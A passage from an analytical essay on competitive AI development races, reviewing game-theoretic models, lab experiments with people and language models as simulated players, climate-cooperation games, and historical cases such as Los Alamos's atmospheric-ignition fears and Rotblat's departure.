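Tan's basic model also assumes that the danger is the same whichever company deploys. If a company instead thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, it has another reason to go first, a "saviour premium" equal to the difference in risk multiplied by the loss, D. Suppose the loss is 10, the company's own risk is 50% and its rival's is 60%. The premium is then 1, which covers the cost of deploying, so the company deploys for any prize. Tan infers that the people most worried about extinction may race the fastest, and that a minor disaster could speed them up. But a company that thinks its rival's AGI is safer has less reason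 to deploy. If the rival's risk is 40%, the prize needed to justify deploying is 4, compared with 2 when the risks are equal.

A firm also gains nothing by waiting, although safety improves with research time in Tan's model, because the calculation compares leading and following at the same moment and therefore at the same level of danger. At a 50% risk and a loss of 100, the threshold would double if holding back delayed the rival long enough to make its AGI just one percentage point safer, since forgoing that delay counts as added risk.

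Tan describes one situation in which a firm would wait. If reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time, the leading firm could ignore the threat of pre-emption and decide whether to deploy on the merits. As the rival got closer to deploying, the firms would race again, and one that thought it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

Tan's remedies make leading less attractive than following. One is a financial liability that falls only on the firm that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out when a firm compares the two. The liability would have to be 2D, twice the loss from a catastrophe, to make a firm as cautious as someone who counted both firms' losses. Because courts would not survive an extinction, the firm would pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post a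 deposit twice the size of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still help.

The equations don't quite match the proposed rule. In the equations, the firm pays only if its AGI fails, but under the rule it would forfeit its deposit for any uncertified deployment. Because that penalty would be certain, it could be smaller than the liability in the equations. At a 50% risk of failure, a deposit of D would have the same effect as a liability of 2D.

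The other remedy is to share the prize. With a 50% risk and a loss of 10, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the firms to deploy as cautiously as their joint interest requires. As the catastrophe gets worse, this share approaches one-half, the point at which neither firm has any reason to go first.

### When one firm's stop persuades the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the size of the danger. In their model, two firms improve their technology at a steady pace until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk rises or stays level as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from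 what they have built.

A firm weighs the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens at any moment, against how fast further progress would increase its profits if its rival stood still. If progress adds 50% a year to profits, the firm wants to stop when the hazard reaches 50% a year. When each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium, because each can stop first knowing that its rival would then choose to stop too.

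Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and is multiplied by about 2.7 every year. With profits growing at 50%, both firms stop after 3.9 years under the paper's formula. If the hazard starts at 10%, they stop after 1.6 years. A higher starting hazard therefore shortens the race, as the exit view predicts. But selfish firms stop late, when the accumulated chance of disaster has already reached 39% in the first case and 33% in the second.

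This exit is also weaker than the one Philippon describes. The firm stops because it expects its rival to follow. It expects this because both firms know the hazard and each knows the other is rational. The authors relax these conditions one at a time.

If a stop takes a long time to notice, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. With enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may still manage to stop. In the paper's example, whose rates can be read as yearly, firms discount the future at 10%, their own progress adds 50% to profits, their rival's progress takes away 25%, and the hazard is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 years on average, so at such a high hazard, slow detection alone does little to prevent a stop.

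Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that noticing a stop takes two years on average. With the same rates, the paper's formulas imply that neither firm ever stops if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Above about 17%, stopping first is better than racing forever. In between, rational firms may stop together or may race until disaster. A lab with rational leaders would also behave like the crazy type if they thought the danger was imaginary.

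Faster news of a halt can make things worse when trust is modest, because a firm then loses less by continuing to race until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could be harmful, but they modelled knowledge of capabilities. A government that wanted labs to stop might therefore try to make halts easy to verify without publishing how close each lab was to AGI.

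### Does slowing down make AI safer?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause development and resume it later instead of stopping for good, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can occur only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does.

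Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on the hazard. Suppose that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's technology, that profits respond to progress as in the previous example, and that the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 12.5% a year, pacing cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing ahead. Between 12.5% and 25%, firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect each other to do. Above 25%, pacing is still an equilibrium but a permanent race is not.

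That last result includes a form of unilateral restraint. When the hazard is high enough, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival is certain to keep racing. Only the leading technology creates danger in this model, so a leader that slows down has a safe period until the rival catches up. It then resumes racing, so this result also supports using up a lead rather than dropping out of the race.

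Pacing is harder when firms can see only each other's deployed models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing in that case lasts only if the lag between building a model and deploying it is short enough. At high hazards, it can last whatever the lag, since racing is unattractive even with a head start.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of delay. In its model, three labs are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three labs follow the pace that maximizes their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%, because safety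 knowledge has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive. If only one lab adopts this pace, the others slow down partway, and the industry gets only some of the benefit.

Gan chose the strength of the commercial contest so that labs in the model would race at a 75% risk, which means the result is not evidence that real labs would. The model does show how strong the contest has to be for them to race. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the fact that each lab counts only part of the harm it causes would together lead a lab to accept only about 0.75 points of extra hazard to save a month, so the desire to win has to account for the rest.

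Delay doesn't always help, either. Gan shows that if all the danger comes from having AI in use, and more capable models are no more dangerous than earlier ones, slower development only prolongs people's exposure to it. Whether waiting saves lives depends on where the danger comes from and how much researchers learn in the meantime.

### As catastrophe approaches certainty

The models give different answers about what Philippon's nearly certain leaders would do.

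| Model | What happens as catastrophe becomes almost certain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Disaster is almost certain only when tiny savings on safety decide the race, and then no team takes precautions. | Teams that don't mind who wins |
| Polborn | Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one firm's caution protects nobody. | Each firm adding to the danger separately |
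| Tan | Firms deploy until the chance of success falls below the cost of deploying divided by the prize. | A real chance that nobody else deploys |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Both firms stop at once if they trust each other and see each other stop. | A rival certain never to stop, or danger that outlasts development |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms can keep pace with safety, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. | Technology that is already far ahead of safety |

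Even Tan's firms stop if catastrophe is likely enough, because the first threshold rises without limit as q approaches 1. If the prize is a thousand times the cost of deploying, they stop at a 99.9% chance of catastrophe. The cost of deploying works like the building cost in Grace's suicide race, except that it includes only what a firm still has to spend when its AGI is ready. Most of the money would already have gone into research and training, so Tan's firms probably stop only when catastrophe is very close to certain.

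In *Racing to Ruin*, too, a firm whose rival is certain never to stop does better by racing than by stopping, whatever the hazard. But the advantage is tiny when the hazard is high. At the illustrative rates above, racing instead of stopping is worth about five months of the firm's current profits when the hazard is 1. When the hazard is 10, and disaster is almost certain within months, it is worth less than two days' profits, which even a slight moral reluctance would outweigh.

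A firm also needs less trust in its rival as the hazard rises. At a hazard of 1, stopping first was worthwhile if the rival had a 17% chance of being rational. At a hazard of 10, about 1% is enough. As in the stag hunt, a company that is nearly certain of disaster needs only a small chance that its rival will stop too, though it does need some chance if it cares only about its profits.

In one variant of *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger can make a firm more willing to continue. This variant assumes that existing technology can still cause a disaster after development stops, so stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh call the result a "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, its progress adds 10% a year to its profits, and its technology becomes more hazardous by five percentage points a year. The firm should stop if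 the hazard is now 10%, but keep going if it is 90%, because it then has so little future left to protect. Leaders who thought the world was already doomed by AI that they or others had built might likewise see no reason to stop.

If the harm fell only on the company that caused it, a high risk would deter companies much more reliably. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which a setback hits only the winner. When players must either always be safe or always be unsafe, mutual safety is the only equilibrium once the risk exceeds about 92%.

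### Facts that would decide between the models

The most important unknown is how rivals respond when one company holds back. Tan assumes rivals deploy anyway, while in *Racing to Ruin* they stop as soon as they see the first firm stop. A long public halt by a leading lab would test this well if the others' spending on large training runs could be compared before and after. A short pause would reveal much less, because rivals could sensibly wait for it to end.

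The lock-in result also depends on how much the runner-up loses. It is strongest when the second company gets nothing, and it disappears when the prize is evenly shared. Economists could study whether AI companies that fell several months behind kept their customers, staff and investors, and whether they caught up. This evidence would be imperfect, since the first AGI might give its developer advantages that no earlier model did.

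Safety researchers could help establish whether danger comes mainly from developing new models or from using existing ones. Stopping training would remove much of the risk if most serious incidents began during training or internal testing of more capable systems. But if most came from models already in wide use, stopping training would leave most of the danger in place, and a company might have to withdraw its products too.

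Labs could measure what extra months of testing achieve by counting how many known faults researchers find and fix in a model, and checking whether the fixes still work in the next model. If the fixes do still work, one company's delay could make everyone safer, provided it shares what it learns and its rivals use it.

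## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Formal models predict what players with fixed aims would do if they calculated correctly. Experiments show what people actually do when moving faster brings larger rewards but also more danger, though only for stakes that researchers can afford. In an experiment published in July 2026 that simulated an AI race, people hardly reacted to a higher risk of losing their winnings. People did react strongly to a higher risk in older experiments where a disaster would hit the whole group, as long as they knew how much restraint would prevent it.

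### Two companies and a private setback

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game that 340 people completed online in 2024 and 2025. Each played a company in a technological race against one competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

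Unsafe development also paid more points in each round, earning 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But it raised the winner's risk of a setback at the end, which wiped out everything earned in the race. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. Tied players faced the same risk as winners, but a player who finished behind faced none.

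Two players who are always safe can each expect half the prize plus one point a round, or 59 points. Two who are always unsafe each get half the prize plus 18 points, or 68 points, if they avoid a setback, so each can expect (1 − p) × 68, where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety earns more points when p is above about 13%. The table shows expected points for players who make the same choice in every round.

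| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt for players who never change course, meaning each does best by matching the other. But players could change course, which made safety harder to sustain. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once and safe from then on wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, being unsafe once carries only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90%, and it earns about 99 points, compared with 59 for always being safe.

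### How people responded to the danger

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference.

The drop between 10% and the two higher risks was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses its direction.) The difference in risk may not have caused the drop. The researchers added the 10%-risk group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60%-risk group. The drop was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and paired players' influence on each other.

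Raising the chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% changed nothing, which seems to support the lock-in view, but nobody in the game could leave the race. A player who chose Safe still moved forward and could still win, so choosing it was more like slowing down than quitting. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round.

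People paid more attention to what their rival had just done. If the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not prove cause and effect. The result fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing persuades the other side to race. People were also more likely to be safe after a rival had been safe, which lends some support to models in which one company's restraint leads another to hold back.

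The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

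People's general attitude to risk did not seem to affect how they played. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who picked safer gambles were no more likely to choose Safe later. If the same were true of companies, appointing cautious leaders would slow the race less than changing how rival companies behave.

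### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers could run far more of these experiments if AI models behaved like human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested whether they do by having language models play the same game. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human players over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

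The models also responded to risk in very different ways. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published rates at each risk level. Its last row comes from a computer simulation of the game in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
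| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp change in the simulation, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Leaders would behave roughly this way if the exit view were right. GPT-5-nano, like the human players, hardly changed its behavior as the risk rose. A researcher could therefore find support for either view by choosing which model to test.

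Even a model with a human-like average may play quite differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People's games were also more varied, falling into all eleven of the common patterns the researchers identified, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

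The models were also easy to steer. The researchers described a company's executive at one of six levels, from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Moving from the most risk-averse level to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the gamble they had picked before the race predicted almost nothing about their choices during it. A model playing a "cautious executive" is following an instruction, so its choices are poor evidence of what a real cautious executive would do.

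A sensible-looking choice also doesn't show that a model has understood the game. In a separate comprehension test, the researchers found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. Models may help researchers find flaws in an experiment before people take part, but researchers can't yet use them to predict how a board of directors would respond to danger.

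### When everyone shares the disaster

In the AI-race game, one player's setback doesn't harm the other. Experiments on climate change come closer to the catastrophe that AI companies fear, because everyone in a group loses together. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

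A player who contributed a fair share of €20 to a successful group kept €20. A player who contributed nothing to a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target. Only one of ten did at 50%, where the two outcomes were worth the same on average, and none did at 10%. A higher risk clearly made people more willing to give up money, but half the groups still failed at a 90% risk, most of them narrowly.

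These players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know. Each member of a ten-person group could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

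If the players know the threshold is 150, they can keep the group safe by buying 15 chips each. A player who then holds back one €1 chip forgoes a €0.05 payment and so saves €0.95, but causes a disaster that costs that player €15. No player therefore has a reason to hold back if the others do their part.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, less than the €0.95 it costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, since it saves ten people €0.15 each and pays them €0.05 each. Each player still does better by letting the others buy chips, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the same calculation for each version of the experiment.

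| Where the threshold could lie | What one more chip saves the buyer on average | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if the group is one chip short | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

Some groups succeeded when an extra chip was worth more to the buyer than the €0.95 it cost, and none did when it was worth less. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had found that uncertainty about where the danger began undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not.

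AI companies face that kind of uncertainty. Philippon lists several reasons why real boards might fail to stop, including the lack of any clear moment at which training the next model becomes dangerous. A company that skips one more training run may lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, as a player does by buying one more chip. The company may therefore see little benefit to itself in stopping today, even if it is quite sure that there is a point of no return.

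The evidence is less clear on whether not knowing the odds also matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some earlier studies found groups did better when they knew the probability of each possible threshold, while others found no significant effect.

### Would a warning help?

A warning sign might narrow the uncertainty before it is too late. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 40 groups in a version of Milinski's game. A group that fell short of the threshold always lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. In the table, $120 is the actual threshold for the first row and the average of the possible thresholds for the others.

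| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning had little effect. The precise one made groups contribute clearly more in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, the average total of $124 left about a one in three chance of disaster, which the players could have removed by each giving about $1.30 more. Only two of the ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding disaster.

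By this standard, an alarming incident at an AI company is a vague warning, because it may convince the company's leaders that the danger is real without showing them how much further they can safely go.

People showed more restraint than self-interest would explain. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that, with no warning, selfish players who were indifferent to risk would have contributed about $11 in total, but real groups contributed about nine times as much. Some players may have given more because they disliked risk, but the gap suggests that models of selfish players can underestimate how far people will hold back, at least when others seem to be holding back too.

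Talking also helps groups avoid disaster. Hurlstone's groups that knew the threshold succeeded far more often than Milinski's groups at a 90% risk, although the average loss from failing was about the same. One difference is that Hurlstone's players could exchange proposals and pledges. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, software made three players in each group contribute the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. When players took over, the groups stuck to that unequal pattern. When players could make pledges, those who had given nothing offered to make up for it, and far more groups avoided disaster. But when the threshold is uncertain, people tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge.

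All of these successes depend on groups cooperating. In Milinski's game, three players could reach the target if they gave everything they had, so a group could succeed even if a few members gave nothing. But three cautious AI companies can't make up for a fourth that builds a model capable of killing everyone. The climate experiments are therefore stronger evidence that companies would keep an agreement than that one would stop alone.

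### Role-playing the race

Tabletop exercises have a more realistic setting but less controlled conditions. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, players play government leaders and company executives as AI advances. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that a race usually emerges between the technology companies, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

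This is what the lock-in view would predict for leaders who are worried but far from certain of disaster. However, the finding rests on the facilitators' impressions, and "often" is too vague to compare with the laboratory results. The players also had to guess how a technology executive would behave. Some may have raced because they thought the role required it, or because a race makes a better game.

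### What a laboratory cannot offer

The sums at stake in these experiments were small. Players in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and Hurlstone's participants earned about $20 on average, half of it for showing up. Larger stakes might make people more careful or make winning harder to resist. The players were also mostly students, university staff or people recruited online, and each made decisions alone, whereas a company's leaders answer to investors, colleagues and lawyers.

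The AI-race game also leaves out the main reason why stopping alone might be futile, which is that a rival's AI could still kill everyone. In the game, a player who falls behind is safe. At a 90% risk, the best strategy in the researchers' simulation is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves a player half a step behind and out of danger.

A closer test would let an unsafe winner destroy both players' earnings and let either player quit. Researchers could then vary how much quitting reduced the risk. On the lock-in view, people would keep playing whenever quitting didn't make them safer. If some quit anyway, that would be evidence for the motives Carlsmith describes, such as refusing to be the one who causes the disaster.

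Even that experiment could not make people believe they were about to die, and Philippon's claim is about leaders who are nearly certain that they will. Participants know they will go home unharmed whatever they choose, so their willingness to run a 90% risk of losing a few pounds is weak evidence of how they would act if they expected to be killed.

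## Past cases in which people faced a possible disaster of their own making

Some people have had to decide whether to continue work that might kill them, or kill everyone. Their choices are more realistic evidence than a game played for a few pounds, although none of them faced quite the same choice as an AI company would. Two of the best-known cases come from the American project to build an atomic bomb.

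### Los Alamos and the burning atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

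Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the gains and losses in a 1946 report. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. They still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The report allowed for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

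It is harder to establish how much risk Compton would have accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate was below that limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

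Neither number is reliable. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also thought Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The memoir is better evidence for Compton's attitude than the interview is for his threshold. In it he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, and that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made without firm assurance that they could not ignite the air or the sea. If Compton held this view in 1942, he was prepared to do what the exit view predicts, even though he believed Germany was working on a bomb. Even the looser version of Buck's threshold is more than 30,000 times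 lower than the 10% chance that Amodei and Musk have given for an AI disaster. But Compton was writing fourteen years later, and he had never had to choose whether to stop. Work on the bomb continued while the physicists calculated the risk, and their results removed the fear.

People also cite the story as evidence of recklessness. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested a bomb anyway. The physicists closest to the problem did not expect this. At the Trinity test in July 1945, Bethe worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. But another scientist at the test recalled that Fermi had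 put the chance at one in ten, and that a frightened colleague who took him seriously went back to Los Alamos before the test.

A fairer criticism is that the physicists may have trusted their calculations too much. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and that those who did it wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord compares the case with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A calculated risk of three in a million is not very reassuring if there is a one in a hundred chance that the calculation is wrong. The argument about the atmosphere had a much larger margin of safety than the one about lithium, but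 nobody outside the project could have known that at the time.

Ord also notes that a German bomb could have set off the same disaster. If Teller had been right, the danger would have remained even if the United States had abandoned its bomb project. An AI company with a determined rival would also face this difficulty.

Germany gave up the race to build an atomic bomb, in a sense, and two stories present this as restraint. In one, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely and got no clear answer, and the prospect displeased Hitler. Nautilus instead attributes the decision not to pursue a bomb seriously to the scientists' doubt that they could finish one in time to affect the war. In the other story, which the Federation of American Scientists (1994) endorses, German physicists quietly played down the possibility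 of a bomb so that nobody would make them build one for Hitler. If true, this would be a striking example of people leaving a race while their rivals continued, but historians have argued about it for decades, partly because the physicists had a strong motive to tell the story that way after losing the war.

### Carrying on without a rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German bomb, but almost none of them left when that fear turned out to be groundless.

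The exception was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled agonizing for months in 1939 before deciding that only the danger of a Nazi bomb could justify working on one. In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

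A remark by General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had already troubled Rotblat. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, which the museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that Groves said at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. But he later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany.

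According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they seem to have made little effort to convince their American colleagues. Allied fears of a German bomb lasted until an intelligence mission called Alsos dispelled them in 1944, according to an official history by the US Department of Energy (2010). No other rival was close to building a bomb, according to the same history. Japan's project suffered from shortages, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

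In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Patrick Marnham names Max Born and Lise Meitner as physicists who refused to take part from the start. He describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once there was no danger of a Nazi bomb. Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason as him had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

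In early 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss why the scientists there were still building a bomb. He recalls in the same museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that Oppenheimer advised him not to hold it, then came and dominated the discussion. With the founding conference of the United Nations due to open that spring, the twenty or so people present concluded that they should finish and demonstrate the bomb so that governments would know about it when they designed the peace. They suspected that the military would otherwise keep it secret after the war. Wilson himself called this conclusion a "rationalization", but the reasoning was not absurd. Some AI developers similarly argue for letting the world see powerful models early.

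Groves's superiors had less need for a new argument. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war in March 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also warned that backing out of using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The project was by then very expensive, and Ord estimates that at its peak it employed a thousandth of the American population.

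Many of the Manhattan Project scientists stopped questioning their work. Richard Feynman, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Looking Back*, recalled that they had started for a good reason and then worked so hard, and with so much pleasure, that "you stop thinking, you know, you just stop".

Work on the bomb continued after the competitor was gone, because the people involved had acquired other reasons to finish it. The lock-in view, which explains dangerous work by competition, has trouble explaining this. The case gives little support to the exit view either, because few of those who stayed thought that completing the bomb would itself be a disaster, though Niels Bohr and others warned of a nuclear arms race afterwards. The case is most informative about remedies. An agreement that ended the rivalry between AI companies might not be enough to stop them if by then their staff wanted to see AGI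 work and their investors wanted a return.

Rotblat's departure also shows that one person's exit may achieve little when nobody knows the reason for it. Security officers at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that its details were false, but the chief of intelligence still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one firm stops, it persuades another because the other firm sees it stop. Rotblat's colleagues saw him leave, but they thought he was leaving for family reasons.

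### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Physicists tried to restrain one another before the Second World War. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish but, as Ord recounts, accepted the majority's decision not to. Szilard also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish, but they did. By the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

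Biologists handled a possible danger better in 1974, soon after they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

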